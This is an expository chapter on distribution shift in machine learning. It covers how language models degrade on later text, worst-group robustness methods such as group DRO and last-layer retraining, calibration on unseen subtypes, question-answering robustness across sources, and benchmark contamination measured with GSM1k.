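On the party task, a model trained on tweets from 2015 had an F1 score of 91.4 out of 100 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what guessing would achieve. The label frequencies also changed, from more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015 to the reverse in 2020. But a model with an F1 score of 91.4 must classify both parties' tweets well, so this change alone would have lowered its score by only a few points. Most of the drop must come from new topics or from phrases that had become more typical of the other party. Criticism of the president, for instance, probably came mainly from Republicans in 2015 and from Democrats in 2020.

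### Language models on later text

Language models learn by predicting the next word, so researchers need no labels to measure how much a model degrades on later text. The usual measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other documents from 2018 and 2019.

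| Text | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, old model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened month by month on all three datasets. The sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable, because 35% of the up-to-date model's training documents in the larger news collection came from the test period, compared with 6% in the smaller one.

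The average increase on ordinary news was small, but some parts of the text had much larger increases, as some of the satellite images did. Performance worsened fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were common in the test documents but absent or much rarer in training, such as "Novichok", a nerve agent used in an attack in 2018. The old model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 over all words. They made up less than 1% of the text, so they had little effect on the average.

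Although the model had not learned new words, it could copy them from earlier in a document. Its perplexity was 695 at a new word's first occurrence and 76 at the second, if the first was still within the text the model could use. If the first occurrence was too far back, perplexity at the second was 2,719.

A larger model did not become outdated more slowly. Lazaridou and colleagues increased the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, from 287 million to 448 million. The larger model's perplexity was 5.5% lower, but its gap to the up-to-date model grew at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data was better than the larger one trained without it. Both models are tiny by current standards, so a much larger model might become outdated at a different rate.

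Thomas and colleagues confirmed the basic pattern on newer web text. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of their three collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They compared each model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, with that of a model trained on the test year. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text, and it grew faster when the training text was the older of the two. Developers always face this faster growth because they can only train on past text.

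An old test score is also a poor guide to later performance. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 dated sets of tasks, including medical questions and patent classification. Using the latest year's score to predict the next year's gave an average error about a third smaller than using the average of all past years. On web text, they also compared models trained on all earlier years with models trained only on the last five. The latest test scores almost always identified the model that would do better the following year, but scores on five-year-old text did so only 51% of the time, which is about chance. Rankings are less stable when models differ in the age of their training data, and the satellite models, which were all trained on the same years, kept their order much better.

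### Missing facts and weaker skill

A language model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data end. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), the cutoff often differs considerably from the release date, and one model can have several partial cutoffs because different stages of training used data of different ages.

Scores often fall on data from after a model's training cutoff. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, GPT-4o judged 70.1% of items from before 2024 correctly but only 48.7% of the newest ones. The failures included errors in combining images with text and false or outdated knowledge. The drop could come from missing facts, but the newer claims may also have been harder to check.

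Such differences in difficulty are common. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the later years. The articles all predate the models by years, so the training cutoff doesn't explain the change. The same models did worse on later years when predicting which papers a scientific article cites.

Giving a model the missing facts helps show whether it fails from lack of knowledge or lack of skill. Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held a given government office in 2019, and accuracy fell as the training data became older. But when they gave models a news article from 2009 and asked questions about it, a model trained up to 2008 and one trained up to 2009 both had an F1 score of 0.47. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports the same contrast for newer models. Their accuracy fell on questions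 about recent news, but GPT-4o-mini answered more than 93% correctly in most cases when it had the full article.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) isolates the effect of missing facts more directly, with questions whose answers changed after the training cutoff, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without a web search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 such questions correctly, and it may have inferred some of those answers from what it already knew. Its training data could not have contained the new answers, so its failures on the other questions do not mean that it reasons less well about 2026 than about 2025.

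Programming problems need little knowledge of current events, so a decline in scores on them would be better evidence of weaker skill. Models score lower on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, when the problems appeared after their training cutoff. But *Test of Time* (2025) reports that this decline disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. This suggests that models scored higher on older problems because the original wording was in their training data, and that they were no less able to solve new ones. The paper also tested eight leading models on 26 months of questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, and found no decline after the cutoff.

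A recent training cutoff does not guarantee that a model knows recent facts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can check citations to scientific papers from memory. Qwen3-235B, whose training data run to June 2025, was still among the models with the highest error rates on recent papers. A model may not reliably remember a paper in its training data, especially if few other texts mention it.

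### Retraining and retrieval

Regular retraining prevents much of the loss. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a steadily widening gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month. The benefit depends on whether the new data include labels. Luu and colleagues compared training on new labelled examples with further training on unlabelled text from the same kind of source. In the table, "old" and "new" mean 2015 and 2020 for tweets, and 1980–1999 and 2010–2016 for scientific papers. All the test examples come from the new period.

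| Labelled examples | Extra unlabelled text | F1, party of a tweet's author | F1, type of a scientific term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | None | 48.4 | 57.2 |
| Old | Old | 47.5 | 66.4 |
| Old | New | 50.8 | 66.8 |
| New | None | 78.0 | 72.5 |
| New | New | 78.3 | 76.0 |

New labels raised the score on tweets by 29.6 points, while new unlabelled text raised it by only 2.4. We would expect this gap under a Y|X-shift, because unlabelled tweets do not show which party now uses a phrase. Extra scientific text helped with the second task, but old text helped almost as much as new, so the gain came mostly from training on more scientific language, whatever its date.

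When labels are expensive, recent examples are often the best to label. Thomas and colleagues trained a model to identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability. It was 2.6 points more accurate in the following year when trained on labelled examples from only the latest year than when trained on the same number from all earlier years. Pretraining on text from only the last five years usually helped on general web text and medical papers, but made no clear difference on papers from other sciences.

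A model can also keep learning while in use. Lazaridou and colleagues updated the old model with small training steps as new documents arrived. On scientific summaries, its perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the 21.38 of the model trained on text from the test period. On ordinary news, overall perplexity fell only from 22.45 to 22.17, but perplexity on the 287 new words fell by 40%. The updates also made the model worse at predicting older text.

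Another difficulty with combining old and new text is that the two can disagree. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) gives the example of sentences in which the basketball player LeBron James plays for two different teams. A model trained on these sentences without their dates may have little confidence in either answer.

Retrieval avoids retraining by finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's input. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, accuracy on news questions often exceeded 80% when the models could retrieve passages from a collection of documents. GPT-4o-mini usually did better when given the full article, so some of the remaining errors came from failing to find the right passage. Models with web search also sometimes fail to use the evidence they have retrieved, and *Retrieved but Not Read* examines why.

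## Subgroups that are rare in the training data

On the satellite images, accuracy dropped severely in Africa, but the average barely changed. A good average can hide poor accuracy on a rare group even when the time and place stay the same. On Waterbirds, a widely used test of this problem, a standard network classified 97.3% of images correctly overall but only 60.0% in its worst group.

### Birds on the wrong background

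*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. A model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird are on the matching background.

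| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of these images and misclassify all 240 in the two mismatched groups. Land predicts the type of bird better than water does, since 98% of the birds on land are landbirds, while only 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. A model that relies partly on the background is therefore most likely to fail on waterbirds on land, which are also the rarest group.

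Sagawa and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It still misclassified 40% of new images in its worst group, so it had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that works on similar ones.

The overall figure of 97.3% weights the four groups by their training proportions. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, the other three must average 97.7%. Suppose those three keep their relative proportions and waterbirds on land make up a share w of the images. Overall accuracy is then

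accuracy = 97.7% − w · 37.7 points

This gives an accuracy of 97.3% when w is 1.2%, as in training, 88.3% when it is a quarter and 78.9% when it is a half. The bird is visible in every picture, so the correct label for a given picture doesn't change, and the whole drop in accuracy comes from an X-shift.

### Comments that mention a group of people

CivilComments, a dataset of 450,000 comments on online articles, shows the problem in unaltered text. Each comment is labeled for toxicity and for the demographic identities it mentions. If insults often name a particular religion, a model can learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments about that religion. Koh and colleagues measure accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities, which gives 16 groups.

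In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ordinary training had the highest average accuracy on CivilComments of the methods compared, but the lowest worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured a worst-group accuracy of 63.2% for ordinary training on a version of the dataset whose smallest group has 1,003 of the 148,304 training comments. The best method in the paper's main comparison, which used no identity labels, reached only 68.6%. The listed identities may also miss some affected comments, since OODSelect, without using those identities, found 25,000 comments on which more accurate models did worse.

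### Reweighting and group DRO

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which makes every group equally common during training. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land then appears about 21 times as often as it would in ordinary training. Group DRO instead prepares for the worst mixture of the groups. An average of several error rates can't exceed the largest of them, so this amounts to minimizing the error of the worst group:

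min over f of [ max over g of error_g(f) ]

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After computing the loss on an example from group g, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the model improves on them. Reweighting instead sets the weights in advance from group sizes, even though smaller groups aren't always harder to learn.

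If a network fits every training example perfectly, the loss is close to zero in all groups, which leaves group DRO little to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues also tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the model predicts hair colour and blond men are the rarest group. With standard training settings, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% for both ordinary training and group DRO. They report that group DRO brought no improvement under these settings, but in their Waterbirds results it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

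Group DRO improved more on ordinary training when the network was kept from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. A network that can't memorize the exceptions gets some images wrong, and with ordinary training those errors fall mainly on the rarest group, where they hardly affect the average.

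Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. For the group DRO model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

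The next table compares the three methods after a wider search for good settings. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

| | Ordinary, average | Reweighting, average | Group DRO, average | Ordinary, worst group | Reweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
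| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Reweighting came close to group DRO on the two image datasets but did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, where it apparently put too much emphasis on the rarest group.

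Group DRO lowers average accuracy only while the groups keep roughly their training proportions. If the four groups in Waterbirds were equally common, the ordinary model would average at most (63.7 + 3 × 100) / 4 = 90.9%, even with perfect accuracy on the other three groups. The group DRO model would average at least 91.4%, its accuracy in its own worst group.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by earlier layers into a score for each label. Suppose the waterbird score is the shape feature plus twice the background feature, where shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird even though the shape feature is correct. Changing the background weight from 2 to 0 would fix the error without changing any feature.

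*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) turns this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting. The method first trains a model on all the data as usual, then keeps the features fixed and retrains only the last layer on a much smaller dataset in which every group is equally common. A small dataset can be enough because the last layer of a ResNet-50 with two labels has only a few thousand of the model's roughly 25 million weights.

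In Yang and colleagues' tests, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 73.7% on CelebA, but only from 63.2% to 64.4% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 63.8%. They ran these tests without background or gender labels, but the Waterbirds result may be partly due to how the dataset was built. Its validation set, the images set aside for choosing settings, shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. If the last layer was retrained on those images, as is common with this method, its training data had balanced backgrounds even without background labels.

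The method also can't recover a feature that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) retrains a classifier on selected features from every layer and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

### Which methods help with which shift

Yang and colleagues tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They divide an input x into core features, which determine the label y, and an attribute a, such as the background:

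P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] · [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] · P(y)

The first factor stays the same under the shifts considered. The second is the effect of the attribute, and the third is the effect of how common each label is. In a simplified version that ignores the core features, the second factor for a waterbird on land is 0.05/0.74 in the Waterbirds training set, so a land background cuts the estimated probability of a waterbird to about a fifteenth. When backgrounds are balanced, the factor is 1 and the background should make no difference.

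This gives four basic types of shift. To find out whether each type harms the features or the last layer, Yang and colleagues balanced the groups while training one or the other. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training.

| Type | Example with birds | Balanced training of features | Balanced training of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds are mostly on water | −0.3 | +8.1 |
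| Attribute imbalance | Few birds of either kind are photographed at night | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | Waterbirds are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attribute | No training picture has snow | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under a spurious correlation or class imbalance, the network seems to learn useful features but weight them badly, so improving the last layer helps. If an attribute is rare for every label, the features themselves may be poor. Yang and colleagues call the gain from balancing the data in this case notable, but at 1.1 points it is small compared with the other gains. Balancing can't help with an attribute that has no training examples.

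Existing methods followed the same pattern, and consistently improved results on spurious correlations and class imbalances but gave little or no improvement on the other two types. One exception was a method that retrains the last layer, which raised worst-group accuracy from 27.7% to 33.1% on Living-17, a test with unseen kinds of animal. Most real datasets combine several types, and Waterbirds has three. Yang and colleagues assigned each dataset to its dominant type, so each average in the table covers only a few datasets.

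### Choosing a model without group labels

Even methods that don't use group labels in training usually need them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds validation set because they pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. If the set had kept the training proportions, its 1,199 images would have included about 14 waterbirds on land, and one mistake would have changed the measured accuracy on that group by about seven percentage points.

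Yang and colleagues found that models can be selected without group labels by choosing the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below the best possible choice with this method, and 15.0 points below it when models were chosen by overall accuracy. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points. Group labels for the training data mattered mainly for methods designed to use them, such as group DRO.

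Worst-class accuracy can miss a group that makes up a small part of its class. In the Waterbirds training mix, if accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 90% to 60%, accuracy on all waterbirds would fall by only 1.5 points. This may be why worst-class accuracy did worst as a substitute on CelebA, where the loss was 5.0 points and hair colour is correlated with gender.

Some training settings help without group labels. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that taking larger steps in training made networks rely less on misleading features. Their tests included Waterbirds and CelebA.

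A model with high worst-group accuracy can still do poorly on other measures. Yang and colleagues found that as worst-group accuracy rose, accuracy on group-balanced data rose too, but precision for the worst class often fell. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct.

| | Sick patients found | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy on worst class | Precision for sickness |
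|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 90% | 50% |

Model B misses far fewer sick patients, but half of its alarms are false. A hospital has to decide which error is worse, and worst-group accuracy doesn't measure that.

### Accuracy on two groups traces a curve

On the rebuilt test sets, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies fell on one straight line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found that the relationship can be nonlinear when only the proportions of subgroups change. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, using every combination of five network types, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four lengths of training. When they plotted accuracy on a majority group against accuracy on a minority group, the points formed a narrow curve, which the researchers call a moon shape.

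Three of the datasets had a spurious correlation, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The other three had only a rare subgroup, such as cartoons among photographs. On the probit scale, the datasets with only a rare subgroup gave straight lines, in agreement with Miller and colleagues, while those with spurious correlations still gave curves.

A controlled experiment supports the view that the correlation causes the bend. Liang and colleagues trained models to decide whether the subject of a CIFAR-10 picture moves by air or by land. Every training set had 10,000 images, split evenly between the two answers, and contained 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. They varied only how strongly being a vehicle correlated with moving by air. The curve bent more as this correlation grew stronger.

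Their mathematical explanation starts with a classifier's cut-off. Suppose that cats make up 80% of indoor pictures and 20% of outdoor ones. Each model gives every picture a cat score and answers "cat" if the score is above its cut-off. The scores of cats and dogs follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. If the models differ only in their cut-offs, accuracy on cats can rise only if accuracy on dogs falls.

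| Cut-off | Cats correct | Dogs correct | Indoor accuracy | Outdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.4% | 30.9% | 85.7% | 44.6% |
| Low | 97.7% | 50.0% | 88.2% | 59.5% |
| Slightly low | 93.3% | 69.1% | 88.5% | 74.0% |
| Neutral | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The last two columns always differ by 0.6 times the difference between accuracy on cats and on dogs, because the share of cats differs by 0.6 between the two groups. Outdoor accuracy rises all the way down the table, while indoor accuracy rises and then falls. A plot of one against the other is a curve, and along part of it one group gains accuracy as the other loses it. Liang and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models.

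This derivation assumes that a picture of a given animal contains no information about its setting, although the setting is plainly visible in the real photographs. It therefore explains the effect of unequal label frequencies in the two groups, but not a network's reliance on the background. Liang and colleagues came closer to modeling that reliance in a simulation where simple linear classifiers received a noisy true feature and a much clearer misleading one. The classifiers' accuracies traced the same kind of curve. After full training, however, they reached almost perfect accuracy on both groups, whereas the real networks stayed on the curve.

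Shared mistakes also distort accuracy estimates based on how often models agree. Liang and colleagues found that the agreement method would overestimate accuracy on all three datasets with spurious correlations.

### Kinds of example absent from training

Reweighting and group DRO need at least a few examples of each group. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) tests models on groups with no training examples, using computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. Every breed and background occurs in training, but each breed is tested only against backgrounds it never appeared with in training. Across the six versions of the test, a ResNet-18 averaged 63.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 63.5% with group DRO. The best method, which makes the features of different training sets more alike, averaged 71.9%. On the hardest version, no method reached 70%,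 even with the larger ResNet-50.

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) groups ImageNet's classes into broader categories and divides each category's classes at random between training and test, so the test contains kinds of animal or object that never occurred in training. A model might learn "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese and then have to recognize a Great Pyrenees as a dog. This is closer to a domain shift, although Santurkar and colleagues call it subpopulation shift. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50.

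| Task | Familiar subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Unseen subtypes, last layer retrained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad categories | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| 30 narrower categories | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| 17 kinds of animal (Living-17) | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| 26 kinds of object (Non-living-26) | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Retraining the last layer on labelled pictures of the new subtypes recovered more than half of each drop, so the features were useful even for subtypes missing from the original training data. Networks trained on the new subtypes from the start did better still. Training with noise, artistic styles or adversarial changes never raised the share of accuracy retained by more than a few percentage points.

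People lost little accuracy on the same shift. Santurkar and colleagues showed workers example pictures from two unnamed categories and asked them to sort new pictures between the two. On two of the four tasks, the difference in accuracy between familiar and unseen subtypes was within the margin of error. When the best model chose between the same pairs, it was more accurate than the workers on familiar subtypes but less accurate on unseen ones.

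Models with higher accuracy on familiar subtypes also kept a larger share of it on unseen ones, so ID accuracy remained a useful guide. Accuracy dropped much more when Santurkar and colleagues chose test subtypes that were distantly related to the training subtypes than when they chose closely related ones.

Unseen subtypes do not always make a spurious correlation more harmful. In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) added coloured squares to pictures so that the colour partly predicted the label. Models picked up even weak correlations between colour and label, but could rely on them less when the test pictures showed new subtypes.

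### High confidence on unseen subtypes

A drop in accuracy does less harm if the model's confidence falls with it, because people can then check the uncertain answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested whether models stay calibrated on unseen subtypes. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

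| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 broad ImageNet categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| 25 orders of living things (iNaturalist) | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

On unseen subtypes, accuracy fell about three times as far as confidence on average. Su and colleagues also damaged pictures of familiar subtypes with blur, noise and similar corruptions until accuracy fell by the same amount. Confidence then fell by an average of 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 for unseen subtypes. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed looks more like the training pictures than a blurred photograph of a familiar one does.

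The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's scores by a constant chosen on familiar data before turning them into probabilities. It reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on unseen subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points for the broad ImageNet categories, and from 19.3 to 8.3 for iNaturalist. After the correction, the mismatch on familiar subtypes was only 1.4 points in both cases. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did not solve the problem either. When set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images, a confidence-based score caught only 12% to 16% of the unseen subtypes on the three ImageNet datasets and 6% on iNaturalist.

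Across the 25 ImageNet categories, models were less overconfident on new subtypes when the category had more subtypes in training, and they stayed well calibrated on "dog", which had 117. Su and colleagues also varied the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of images fixed. Going from one to four reduced the increase in calibration error on unseen subtypes from 31 to 23 points, so the benefit came from variety rather than extra images.

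### Larger and pretrained models

Pretraining on more data seems to help with rare groups. Yang and colleagues compared networks pretrained on standard ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet, and a still larger collection of web images. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the pretraining dataset grew. On CivilComments, *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that larger pretrained language models had higher average accuracy than DistilBERT, a small model. Their gap between average and worst-group accuracy was also a third to almost a half smaller than that of DistilBERT trained with group DRO. The larger models had also trained on toxic comments in several languages, so their size may not be the cause.

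The newest results are less encouraging for unseen subtypes. Su and colleagues replaced their ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which did not include the unseen subtypes. The drop in accuracy hardly changed. Confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, and calibration error rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2. The pretrained features also made new subtypes easier to detect. A score based on an image's distance from the training categories ranked an unseen subtype as more unusual than a familiar one 75% of the time, up from 45%. Su and colleagues did not test large image-text models, whose web training data may already contain many of the subtypes that are new to a smaller network.

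## Language models given new sources and new users

A model that answers questions about encyclopedia articles well can do much worse on product reviews, even when the same kind of workers write the questions under the same rules. Miller, Krauth and colleagues measured this with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). Each SQuAD question comes with a passage from Wikipedia, and the answer is a word or phrase in that passage. More than 100 models lost an average of 17.4 points when the passages came from Amazon reviews instead.

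### SQuAD rebuilt from four sources

Miller and colleagues built four new test sets by following SQuAD's original procedure closely, just as other researchers had followed the original procedures when rebuilding the image tests. They gave the workers who wrote the questions the same instructions and interface, and matched the passage lengths. One test set uses Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had left out, as they stood around June 2016, when SQuAD appeared. The other three use New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

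The scores are F1 scores, which here measure how many words a model's answer shares with an accepted answer. If the accepted answer is "baseball", the answer "baseball team" scores 67 out of 100. The last two columns of the table describe a straight line fitted to the models' new scores against their original ones.

| Source of the passages | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope | R² |
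|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The human participants were the researchers themselves, who first practised on 500 questions and compared their answers with the accepted ones. Their scores fell almost as much on the new Wikipedia articles as on the Amazon reviews, so changing the source from Wikipedia to Amazon lowered human scores by about 0.3 points, compared with about 16 for models.

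Miller and colleagues tested whether scores fell because more of the new questions were of harder types. They grouped questions by the type of answer, by how much the question's grammar differed from the passage's, and by the reasoning required. They predicted each model's new score from its score on each group and the new proportions of the groups. These predictions explained little of the drop. For example, about 17% of questions in both the New York Times and Amazon sets required combining several sentences, up from 9% in SQuAD, but the drop on Amazon was more than four times as large as the drop on the New York Times. The cause is probably an X-shift in something these categories do not capture, such as informal wording.

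The slopes above 1 suggest that better models lose less under shift. Most of that advantage disappears on the probit scale, as it did on CIFAR-10. The table applies the scale to F1 as if it were accuracy.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 0.57 |
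| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 0.75 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 0.24 |

A linear trend can fit a hundred models well and still be wrong about the one a developer would choose. XLNet had the highest SQuAD score but came fifth on Amazon and lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, where BERT lost about two. Its close relative XLNet-123 did not have this problem, and Miller and colleagues did not find the cause.

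Training on more kinds of questions helped some models. Miller and colleagues tested models trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of them, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, and well above the line. Many of the others stayed close to the line.

### Robustness before and after fine-tuning

A language model can also answer SQuAD questions without training on SQuAD. In zero-shot use, it receives only the passage and the question. With in-context learning, the input also includes a few solved examples, but the model's weights do not change. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on labelled examples of the task.

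Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues compared these approaches in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), using more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They used SQuAD as the familiar dataset and 15 others as new ones, including the four that Miller and colleagues built. Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD to mark the answer in the passage followed the same trend, whatever their architecture. Size made little difference to the effective robustness of BERT and GPT-2 models, and two training methods designed to improve robustness did not raise it.

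Zero-shot use and in-context learning gave results well above that trend. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model using in-context learning, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Effective robustness also fell gradually as Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples used to fine-tune two GPT models from 16 to 1,024. As with CLIP, part of the difference between the approaches comes from the baseline of models trained on the familiar dataset.

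### Leaked questions and the arithmetic test GSM1k

SQuAD has a public development set, which developers use to compare versions of a model, and a hidden test set. Miller and colleagues found that scores on the two sets agreed closely for all but three of the models they examined, and those three had trained directly on the development set. Large language models can also train on evaluation data by accident, because their training text comes largely from the web, where many test questions and answers are public.

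Leaked questions can make an ordinary new test look like a distribution shift. Suppose that a model has memorized a share m of an old test and answers a share a of the other questions correctly. If a new test has equally difficult questions, then

old score = m + (1 − m) · a

new score = a

drop = m · (1 − a)

If a model has memorized m = 30% of the old questions and can solve 60% of such questions, it scores 72% on the old test and 60% on the new one. A model that has memorized the same share but can solve 95% scores 96.5% and 95%. The first model appears far less robust, although the new questions are no harder. The scores fall because memorization inflated the old ones, not because either model lost ability. A small drop is also poor evidence that the old questions did not leak, because memorizing them barely raises a strong model's score.

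Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for such a drop on GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. They had people write GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems, without help from language models. The writers matched the estimated number of steps in GSM8K's solutions. The researchers discarded any problem for which a second person reached a different answer, then chose from the rest so that the sizes of the answers also matched GSM8K's.

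Tests with people suggest that GSM1k and GSM8K are very similar. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k is no harder and may be slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on the old problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of the Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of 2024, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could solve new problems. For example, Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still answered more than half of GSM1k correctly.

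The leading models may have trained on cleaner data, or they may have been able to solve the problems even without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The company seems unlikely to have removed test questions from only that model's training data. The formula above also predicts this pattern.

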